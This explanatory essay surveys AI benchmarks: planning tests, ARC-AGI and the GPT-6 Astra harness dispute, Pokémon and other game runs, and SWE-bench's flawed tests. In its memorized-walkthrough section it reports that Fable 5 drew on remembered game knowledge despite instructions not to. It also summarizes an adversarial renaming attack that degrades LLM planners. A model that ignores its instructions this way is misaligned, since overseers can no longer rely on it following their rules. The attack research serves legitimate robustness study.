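OpenAI released GPT-5 only four months after GPT-4.1. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the jump in performance mostly to GPT-5's training for reasoning. Several models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found a 1,729-step plan for the elevator problem.

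Leaked solutions can't explain these results, because the problems were new. Familiarity with the domains could have helped, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the eight domains even when they were disguised. But in the four it never recognized, it solved 134 disguised problems, compared with 141 standard ones. Retrieval of familiar wording had seemed a good explanation of GPT-4's results, but it doesn't easily explain Gemini's.

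The planners lost, but they had far fewer computing resources. They ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs over 1,000 GiB. Results also varied by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 spanner-collecting problems, where LAMA solved 15, but only 16 of the 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34. In Blocksworld it often used a well-known shortcut, putting every block on the table and building the towers from there. This still counts as planning in the test, but it requires less search than the length of the plans suggests.

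### What is left of "cannot plan"

The claim that language models can't produce valid long plans on their own is false for the best reasoning models. Kambhampati joked that a rogue GPT-4 could be stopped with a simple planning problem, but that tactic would not work on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three narrower claims are still true.

A sound planner never returns an invalid plan, and a complete one finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. No language model guarantees either by itself. When the Arizona group gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals, it correctly identified 27 as impossible and produced a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. One answer included the justification that a block two levels up counted as being on top of the lowest one. Guarantees matter a great deal to someone who wants to run a power station on such plans, but less to someone worried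 about what an agent might do, because people also carry out dangerous plans without them.

The models are also still sensitive to wording, and misleading names can be harder for them than random strings. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent such names, rewarding it whenever another model's plan failed. Only the names changed, so every problem remained solvable. The invented names cut planning performance by over 70% in some cases, even for methods designed to be robust, and they worked against models other than the one used in training. The models often seemed to understand the renamed domain but planned badly in it. This shows that even strong reasoning models, unlike conventional planners, don't handle the rules independently of the names. It doesn't show how often ordinary wording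 causes such failures, because the names came from a deliberate search for the worst case.

Finally, language models are a very expensive way to solve such problems. In 2024 o1-preview took about 40 seconds for each small Blocksworld problem and cost $42 per hundred problems, while Fast Downward, a free planner, solved every problem on a personal computer, taking about a quarter of a second for each. This may not limit agents much. Valmeekam and colleagues note that even ordinary language models are good at translating problems into the formal language that planners use, so an agent that can run programs could use a planner to do the search.

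## ARC-AGI and the dispute over abstraction

Chollet's puzzle test ARC, now known as ARC-AGI, requires the solver to work out a rule from a few examples, unlike a planning problem, which states all its rules. Chollet said language models lacked the ability to infer rules this way. The best models now score above 90% on all three versions of the test, at least under some conditions, and researchers disagree about what that proves.

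### An ARC puzzle

Each puzzle in the original 2019 test shows a few pairs of colored grids. Language models receive the grids as rows of digits, with one digit per color. The grids below follow the rule of an original puzzle that *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes. Here 0 is black, 2 red, 3 green, 4 yellow and 5 gray.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 0 5<br>0 5 0<br>5 0 0 | 3 3 3<br>4 4 4<br>2 2 2 |
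| Example 2 | 5 0 0<br>0 5 0<br>5 0 0 | 2 2 2<br>4 4 4<br>2 2 2 |
| Test | 0 5 0<br>5 0 0<br>0 0 5 | ? |

Both examples fit the rule that the position of the gray cell sets the color of its row: red for left, yellow for middle, green for right. The first example alone would also fit a rule that the top row always turns green, the middle row yellow and the bottom row red, but in the second example the top row turns red. Under the gray-cell rule, the answer is a yellow row, a red row and a green row. A solver gets credit only if every cell is right.

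Chollet designed the test around a definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. A program that plays chess well after millions of practice games is highly skilled, but someone who plays decently after ten games has shown more intelligence by this definition. So that people and machines can be compared fairly, the puzzles require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what an object is, how to count and what "inside" means. Each puzzle also has its own rule, so memorizing other puzzles should not help much.

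### The first two versions

For years the test was very hard for machines. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. Language models on their own scored close to zero. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 scored far below people even on ConceptARC, a simpler set of similar puzzles.

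Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests and tests commercial models on unpublished puzzles. It calls the set for commercial models semi-private because the puzzles have to pass through the companies' servers and could leak. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle. People take about five minutes to solve a typical ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and half a minute to solve an older one.

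| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best contest entry | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3-preview | 88% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Early 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Best contest entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
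| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |

Costs fell as well. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists o3 at $4,500 per puzzle and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored higher, at $0.52. The contest entries ran on small budgets, so their scores aren't comparable with those of the commercial models. The 2025 winner cost about $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

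### Games without instructions

In March 2026 ARC Prize replaced the static puzzles with ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block slide left, and discover after more tries that the level ends when the block reaches a certain corner. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones.

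The score depends on how few actions the player needs. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, an agent that needs *a* actions for a level that takes people *h* actions scores

(*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>

for that level, with a cap slightly above full credit. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person therefore gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, an agent that finished only the first level at human speed would score about 7%. People can solve 100% of the games according to the paper, but this means that at least two of about ten testers finished each one, not that everybody did.

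When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol in early July, 30.16% with Claude Opus 5 later that month, and 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra in September. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning. The model translated games into algebraic notation and solved five that no model had solved before.

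The squared formula makes such gains look more sudden than they are, since an agent that cuts its actions from five times the human number to twice the human number raises its score from 4% to 25%. But this probably isn't the main reason for the jump. ARC Prize found that a frontier model usually plays a game about as efficiently as a person if it has figured out how the game works, and otherwise makes no progress.

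Success on the older puzzles did not reliably predict success on the games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. As late as November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.55% on the same tests.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. ARC Prize reported both that score and the 62.7% on the same day, from the same set of private games but with different scaffolds.

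An agent playing one of these games sends the model a new request every turn. ARC Prize's Standard harness discards the model's hidden reasoning after each move and includes only its visible notes in the next request. If the model works out on turn 12 that a certain key rotates the yellow bar but doesn't write this down, it may have to discover it again on turn 13. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses two features of OpenAI's interface. One keeps the hidden reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, condenses the record of the game when it gets too long instead of cutting off old information.

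ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs for each setting of the model's reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
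| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. That is odd if the adapter helps mainly by keeping the hidden reasoning, because there should be little to keep when reasoning is off. Better handling of the long record may explain much of the gain, but ARC Prize's figures do not separate the effects of the two features. In the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which carries over to the next turn.

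ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7% as the score to compare with other models' scores because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the same kind of test. Comparing 99.9% with 7.8% would mix the improvement in the model with the effect of a different scaffold. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

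OpenAI had raised this objection before Astra. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's low official score on the missing features. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. OpenAI has a point, since people who play these games remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and customers can switch on the same features for real work. The Standard score is better for comparing models, but the adapter score is more relevant to what a deployed agent could do.

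The adapter also differs from scaffolds that tell the model how to play. With a scaffold built at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, which is why the *ARC-AGI-3* paper dismisses such scaffolds as a measure of progress towards AGI. NVIDIA's scaffold instructs the agent to write a working model of the game in code and correct it whenever a prediction fails. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that this scaffold raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 85.1% on the 25 public games. The skeptics' objection that gains depend on the scaffold is strong here, because the scaffold contributed a strategy. It is weaker against Astra's adapter score, because the adapter only preserved what the model had already worked out.

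Several later models have come close to that score, and one has passed it. ARC Prize's list shows Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%, all in November 2026. The list uses the adapter score for the original GPT-6, so these numbers do not show progress from 62.7%.

### Training on similar puzzles

High scores on the private sets are the best evidence that models infer new rules. Those puzzles are unpublished, so the scores can't come directly from published solutions, and falling costs make it less likely that models simply try huge numbers of answers.

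Private puzzles protect less against memorization when they closely resemble public ones, though. A company can have a model invent ARC-like puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, a "new" puzzle may be close to one the model has practiced. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that this probably happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not, citing a line in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning that matched the digit 3 with green and 6 with magenta. These are the standard ARC colors, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any color code.

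This shows that Gemini's training included a good deal of ARC material, but not how much the material helped. A preliminary experiment by Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gives a better idea. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" and tested GPT-5.2 on the public puzzles, with two runs each. On ARC-AGI-1 its scores fell from 77.2% and 80.8% to 63.2% and 67.1%. On ARC-AGI-2 they fell from about 23% to 16.8% and 13.5%. The digits should make no difference to someone who has understood the puzzle, so part of the model's skill was tied to the usual format. ARC training may not explain all of the loss, since models see far more tables of digits than tables of punctuation marks. But GPT-5.2 kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 score, whereas GPT-4 lost nearly all of its planning score when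 Kambhampati's group disguised the blocks.

A high ARC-AGI-1 score does not require general ability. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only seven million parameters that scored 45% after training on ARC puzzles. It also describes a system by Pang that reached 77.1% at about $2.56 per puzzle by having a language model evolve candidate solutions and reuse parts of earlier ones. The large general models did well without such specialized training or search, but the score alone does not show which approach a system used.

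The shortcut is harder to use on ARC-AGI-3, because its private games deliberately use mechanics that the public ones lack. Even so, the fast gains could mean either that models have become much better at exploring unfamiliar situations or that companies learned to train on games of this type once the format was public. A computer can check whether an agent has won such a game, so companies could generate practice games much as they could generate puzzles. Outsiders cannot see how many such games, if any, went into Astra's training.

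### Right answers from unintended rules

A different objection is that a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Beger and colleagues tested this with the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They asked three reasoning models for both the output grid and the rule in plain words. Team members then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fit the examples in an unintended way, and those that were wrong.

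With text input and medium effort, o3 produced 77.1% of the grids correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 60.2%. People, who saw pictures, got 73%. Researchers also examined the rules behind the correct grids, using runs in which the models had access to Python as well. About 27% of o3's and Gemini's rules were unintended or wrong, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the answer was the color in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to take the least frequent digits and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

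The comparison with people isn't quite fair. People never saw the digits, so they could not have based rules on them, and the team could not classify 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers. A rule that the designers did not intend may also be valid for the examples given. Still, colors have no natural order, and a solver that sorts them by their code numbers will fail when the code changes.

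The study also found that accuracy, which overstated the models' grasp of the rules in text, understated it when the puzzles were shown as images. When o3 saw images and could use Python, only 29.2% of its grids were correct, but 40.0% of its rules captured the intended idea. It often understood a puzzle but failed to produce the correct grid.

The models in that study date from 2025. *PotARCin* tests newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, by asking them to use each puzzle's rule in five other ways: writing a program for it, telling valid examples from invalid ones, inventing an example, repairing a faulty one, and working back from an output to a possible input. These three models solved 84–89% of the public training puzzles in the usual way, but each of the five models in the study passed all five tests on only 21–58% of the puzzles. On 50 newly written puzzles,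 the range was 1–8%.

Those last figures are less damaging than they look, because passing five tests in a row is hard even for a competent solver. Someone with an independent 80% chance on each would pass all five only 33% of the time. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and nobody measured how people would do. It is more telling that models often failed to follow rules they had stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program for a rule but got another test of the same rule wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only about a fifth of the time.

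*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) found similar unreliability in smaller, openly available models. The researchers generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Yet puzzles that required the same operation, such as recoloring or moving an object, tended to produce similar activity inside the model even if they looked quite different. This held when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike in other respects. The model therefore seems to represent something abstract, but the paper did not show that the model uses this representation to reach its answers.

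Together these studies suggest that the models infer real rules much of the time, but also pick up accidental features of the examples and apply correct rules inconsistently. This is better evidence for the skeptics' reply about brittleness than for the older claim that models only retrieve.

### Chollet's later position

Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year, but o3-preview scored 88% six months later. If o3 counts as a language model, his forecast was wrong. Beger and colleagues quote him calling the result "a genuine breakthrough, marking a qualitative shift in AI capabilities".

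The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which lists Chollet as the benchmark's designer, says that plain language models are still limited to memorization and retrieval, while reasoning models have some "fluid intelligence", the ability to deal with problems they have not met before. But it says reasoning models can automate work only in fields where they already have enough knowledge and where answers can be checked exactly during training. It argues that people's ability to reason does not depend on knowledge of the field in this way.

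Astra's results also challenge this criticism, because the games are designed not to depend on outside knowledge and come with no explanation. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. In a September post that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize acknowledged that it had expected efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines. It called Astra a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalization, but did not claim that Astra was AGI. It noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

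Chollet has therefore changed both the test and part of his claim, while keeping his definition of intelligence. He used to hold that systems built on language models can't adapt to anything new, and now holds only that they adapt less broadly than people. Changing the test is not necessarily evasive. ARC Prize said from the start that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and the paper describes the gap between people and machines as a moving target. But if ARC Prize replaces each version once models pass it, no score on any one version can refute the view that current methods fall short of general intelligence. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Many people would fail a test of open-ended innovation, whereas the earlier versions used tasks that ordinary people could do without training.

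## Long video games

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are small. A role-playing game such as Pokémon Red, released for the Game Boy in the 1990s, takes a person many hours, and an early oversight can block progress much later. The player explores towns and caves, catches creatures and trains them to fight, and wins badges from eight gym leaders before facing the final opponents. To reach those opponents, the player has to cross a cave called Victory Road by pushing boulders onto switches. This takes an ability called Strength, which the player gets by returning a man's gold teeth, found on the ground in a park visited long before.

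An agent that plays the whole game makes thousands of decisions, each starting from the situation that earlier ones produced. Short benchmarks seldom contain such chains. The record soon outgrows the context window, which is the amount of text and images a model can process at once, so the agent depends on summaries and its own notes. It also has to explore and to notice when it is going in circles, which the agents of 2023 rarely managed. But a player can recover from most mistakes in the game. Lost battles can be retried without limit, so an unreliable agent can still finish if it keeps going.

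### The Pokémon runs

David Hershey of Anthropic started a livestream called Claude Plays Pokémon in February 2025. His scaffold gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet screenshots, facts read from the game's memory, a navigation tool and stored notes, which a second copy of Claude helped maintain. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Claude model, without these aids, had failed to leave the starting location.

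In May 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a sister version of the same game. Joel Z, a software engineer with no ties to Google, ran the project. His scaffold supplied a small map, data on which squares were walkable, and helper agents with ready-made instructions for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. He was still changing the scaffold during the run (*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*).

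The table below lists the main runs. The step counts for o3 and GPT-5 come from TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. Two forum posts, *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* and *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, cover the Opus runs. The last two rows come from the companies' own accounts, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and a July 2026 post by OpenAI.

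| Model | Game | Help from the scaffold | Reported length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Game facts, navigator, notes, critic | About 35,000 actions | Reached the area of the third gym |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Map, walkable squares, helper agents | 406 hours | Finished |
| o3 | Red | More than Claude had | 18,184 steps | Finished |
| GPT-5 | Red | More than Claude had | 6,470 steps | Finished |
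| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Walkable squares, notes | 230,000 steps | Stuck in Victory Road |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | Walkable squares, notes | 30,000 steps to Victory Road | Stuck there for months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | The same, plus zoom and saved screenshots | – | Finished in May 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed (remake of Red) | Screenshots only | – | Finished |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | FireRed | Screenshots only | – | Finished |

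The 406 hours are from Gemini's second complete run. Its first, with an earlier version of the model and a less developed scaffold, took about twice as long. A person needs around 25 hours to complete FireRed, according to qingze's blog post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Gemini's total includes the time the model spent thinking while the software froze the game, so slow computation accounts for some of the difference.

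The Opus runs best show where agents get stuck. Opus 4.5 spent weeks in an office building looking for a key card that lay on the floor. It had classed items on the ground as worthless, and it rarely saw the card and often misidentified it as a person when it did. The search took just over 50,000 steps, compared with 29,000 for the whole game up to that point, and ended when Opus 4.5 picked up the card for no apparent reason. A mansion whose barriers open and close with switches took another 112,000 steps. There the model kept writing its mistakes into its notes, a problem similar to the one in an experiment where Sinha and colleagues made models perform worse by filling their records with errors.

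Opus 4.5 also left the gold teeth behind on its first visit to the park. Much later, it realized it needed Strength and used its notes to find its way back quickly. The *Follow-up* judges that some earlier models could not have recovered from that mistake, and it attributes much of the run's progress to persistence.

In Victory Road, Opus 4.6 solved the first boulder puzzle by pushing the boulder to every square it could reach. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributes the difficulty to poor vision, but a viewer disagreed in the comments. He had watched Opus 4.6 notice the odd-looking square, consider that it might be a switch, and then dismiss it as decoration. The model had once noted what switches look like but later deleted the note while tidying up. If he is right, the model failed more because of its reasoning and memory than its vision.

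Opus 4.7 could see the switches without using the new zoom tool. It also gave up failing tactics sooner, although this sometimes meant leaving a cave it could have finished.

### Rich and thin scaffolds

The early models could not reliably tell from the pixels where the character could walk. If the scaffold reads the walkable squares from the game's memory and a program plots the route, the model only has to choose where to go and how to fight. Completing the game then shows that the model can pursue goals in a sensible order for thousands of steps, but shows little about whether it can find its way around. A model that fails with screenshots alone might plan well and still lose because it mistakes a door for a wall. Gemini's success and Claude's failure in 2025 were therefore on different tasks and don't show which model was better.

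A more informative test is to remove help and see whether newer models still finish. Joel Z did roughly this with Gemini, which by early 2026 had won without the map, the data on walkable squares or the ready-made helpers, though it could still write its own pathfinding programs. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then finished FireRed from screenshots. This is good evidence against the view that the scaffold is mainly responsible for the models' success, since the models got further as the scaffolds shrank. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had published its scaffold and the number of attempts and steps, but it had not done so when qingze tried to reproduce the run in July 2026.

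### Memorized walkthroughs

Qingze wrote a scaffold of about 800 lines that let Fable 5 play a Chinese fan translation of FireRed. Each turn, the scaffold gave the model one screenshot, its own notes and a tool for pressing buttons. The model summarized the history every 20 turns. The game kept running while the model computed its next move. Fable 5 won its first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40.

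Then qingze read the model's reasoning. At turn 78, Fable 5 had written that it should fetch Oak's Parcel from a shop in the next city and bring it to the professor. The parcel first came up in the game 141 turns later. On a later route, the model recognized an ordinary opponent by his opening line and tried to recall which creatures he used. Its instructions were not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon.

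For comparison, qingze ran the same model, Fable 5, on Pokémon Crystal, which is set in a different region. It never got across the first route in 763 turns, during which restarts sent it back to the beginning three times. It correctly worked out that the character can jump down ledges but not climb them, and it searched methodically for a gap. Qingze concludes that the model plays well where its memory of the game is detailed.

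That may be so, but one session with each game is weak evidence, and the Crystal session ended when the money ran out. Other models have finished Crystal with more help. A remembered walkthrough also helps with only part of the game. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, the models know the plot and roughly where important items are but little about how to solve individual puzzles, and the Claude models lost most of their time on the puzzles.

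Games that the models can't have memorized are a better test. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. Knowledge of the first Slay the Spire probably helped, but no walkthrough for that day's challenge existed. The software company Quesma (2026) tested models on Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around, and found no sign that they had memorized the solutions. Quesma reported that in one round Opus 5 did almost as well as Fable 5, while Grok 4.5 did much worse than its official benchmark scores suggested and Gemini 3.6 Flash cost over $260 to run on levels it never solved. In August, newer versions of Grok and Gemini Flash did far better. derekjames, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, describes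 a ten-room text adventure that he wrote and that Opus 5 solved. He had been publishing articles about it since April, so some of its details may have been online.

Given these results, memory is unlikely to explain all of the progress. It is harder to tell whether training on games contributed. When a reader asked if Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on Pokémon, another replied that Anthropic would have done so earlier if it were going to, and that the improvement looked gradual. That's a reasonable guess, but outsiders can't check it.

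### What a single run leaves open

A livestream of one completed game shows a single run, which isn't enough to estimate a success rate. Completion times can also vary widely between runs. When Karten and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 several times on the opening of another Pokémon game with the same scaffold, its times ranged from under six and a half hours to almost 21 hours.

Opus 4.7's win was also partly due to luck. Earlier Claudes often used an ability called Dig to escape from caves when they got confused, which reset the puzzles they were working on. Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig when none of its creatures could learn it, and later threw the item away.

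Unfinished runs are just as hard to interpret. Hershey restarted the stream whenever a new Claude model came out, so nobody knows whether Opus 4.5 would have got through Victory Road with more time.

Step counts aren't comparable either, because each project defines a step differently. Opus 4.7 could queue more button presses in one step than Opus 4.6, and one viewer suspected that it needed more presses to make the same progress. Nobody has run the older models in the newer scaffold to find out, mainly because of the expense. *Research Notes*, written by an independent tester in 2025, estimated that just getting Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Mt. Moon, an early cave, would take about 50,000 steps and $1,500.

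Opus 4.5 later got through Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps. The scaffolds differed and the first figure was only an estimate, but chance or record-keeping alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The runs show that the models improved a great deal, but they were not controlled tightly enough to measure by how much or to rank models from different companies.

### Tests with a fixed protocol

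*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) combines six existing games into one benchmark. In the easiest, the agent does tasks such as walking to a blue ball, which take a person seconds. The hardest is NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master and in which death is final. The software generates new levels for each attempt, so memorizing solutions helps little. Models received the game state as text, with or without an image, and had access to the last 16 observations.

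Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the text version of the BALROG benchmark, with an average progress of 32.6%, just ahead of GPT-4o. In NetHack, the best model, o1-preview, scored only 1.5%. The NetHack score depends on how deep the agent gets and how experienced its character becomes, according to *BALROG*, a summary by the research institute Epoch AI. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly called this very dangerous when asked. Paglieri and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap. A model that has read the guides to a game can't necessarily play from them.

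Those scores are from 2024, before most reasoning models existed, so we can infer little from them about current systems. NetHack still has a reputation for difficulty. The textbook chapter *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) tells students not to expect a high score, whether they or their agents are playing.

VideoGameBench is closer to qingze's setup, since models get raw screenshots and the game keeps running while they choose their next action. According to qingze, the best models completed 0.48% of its games and between 0 and 0.9% of Pokémon Crystal. Fable 5 did far better than that when it earned its first badge in FireRed, but not when it failed in Crystal.

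Karten and colleagues designed their own contest to fix the problems with the livestreams. Agents had to reach and defeat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald, passing 15 set milestones, while the game ran in real time. All times are for this opening section only:

| Player | Time |
|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Contest winner (small neural networks trained for this game) | 40 minutes |
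| Average person | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best contest entry that relied on a language model throughout | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organizers' scaffold | About 2 hours 24 minutes |

The winning team had a language model divide the task into parts and write a script for each. The team then trained the small networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks by reinforcement learning.

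A language model with a scaffold built for the game could play the opening almost as fast as an ordinary person. Without a scaffold, the models made almost no progress and wandered about or repeated failed actions. Even Claude Code and Codex lost track of where they were in the game. METR, by contrast, found that an elaborate scaffold added little on its own tasks, so the skeptics' point about scaffolds held much better for games than for code, at least with the models of that winter. The later FireRed runs suggest that the point now holds less well, but those runs didn't follow this protocol.

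Karten and colleagues also had language models play Pokémon battles against each other and compared the results with 49 standard benchmarks. Across the 16 models they could compare, the rank correlation between battle results and a benchmark averaged only 0.45, where 1 would mean the same order. Some models with top scores elsewhere did very badly in battle. The sample is small, but the result fits the reply that progress is narrow, because high scores on the usual tests did not reliably carry over to battles against an opponent who hides information and fights back.

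Epoch AI's 2026 *Earthborne Rangers benchmark* tests whether agents improve with practice at a card game that takes people two to four hours per playthrough. The agents get the rulebook, may take notes and can play up to 30 times, knowing that only the last fifth of their playthroughs counts. An expert human reached 20 of the 21 objectives. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored far lower and did not improve over their playthroughs.

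Failing to learn from repeated play is a more serious weakness than playing slowly. A person usually learns a good deal from playing a game 30 times, while an agent that doesn't will keep relying on what it learned in training. Newer models may have begun to change this. In Anthropic's own test with Slay the Spire, access to saved notes improved Fable 5's results three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's, although both gains could have been small.

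## Coding benchmarks, leaked data and overfitting

The most widely quoted scores for AI agents come from programming tests. On SWE-bench, the best-known of these, the top score rose from about 2% to about 80% in less than two and a half years. The skeptics' objection that test material may have been in the models' training data is especially plausible here, because both the problems and their solutions come from public code.

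### How SWE-bench works

Programmers share code on GitHub, a website where users report bugs in messages called issues. Someone with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers accept or reject. SWE-bench contains 2,294 issues from 12 popular Python projects, along with the pull requests that resolved them.

In one issue, the username check in Django, a toolkit for building websites, accepted names that ended in an invisible line break. This happened because the check's search pattern used a dollar sign, which in Python matches the end of a text but also the position just before a final line break. The fix replaced the dollar sign with \Z, which matches only the very end.

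The model gets the issue and the repository (the project's code and files) as it was before the fix. It has to change the code without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For Django, such a test would submit a name with a line break at the end and check that it is rejected. Other tests already pass and have to keep passing, so a fix that breaks something else gets no credit.

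| Date | Problem set | System | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | Claude 2 | 1.96% |
| 2024 | SWE-bench | Honeycomb | about 22% |
| Late 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | Best system | about 45% |
| Mid-2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4 with tools | 73.2% |
| October 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | TRAE with Doubao-Seed | 78.8% |
| February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Best model | 80.9% |

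The two 2025 scores are leaderboard entries listed in *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026), and the last score comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The early rows aren't comparable with the later ones. Claude 2 had no tools and had to write the whole change in one reply, based on files a search program had picked. Many of the original problems were also vague or had unfair tests, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and in August 2024 published 500 good ones as SWE-bench Verified. Within Verified, the best score still rose from about 45% to 81%. Epoch AI points out that this set mostly tests whether a model can fix simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

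### Flawed tests

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed to six percentage points in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were responsible, OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of these problems.

In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too strict. For one bug in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that gives the function a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue left out. For example, one pull request for the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs, but the model was told about only one.

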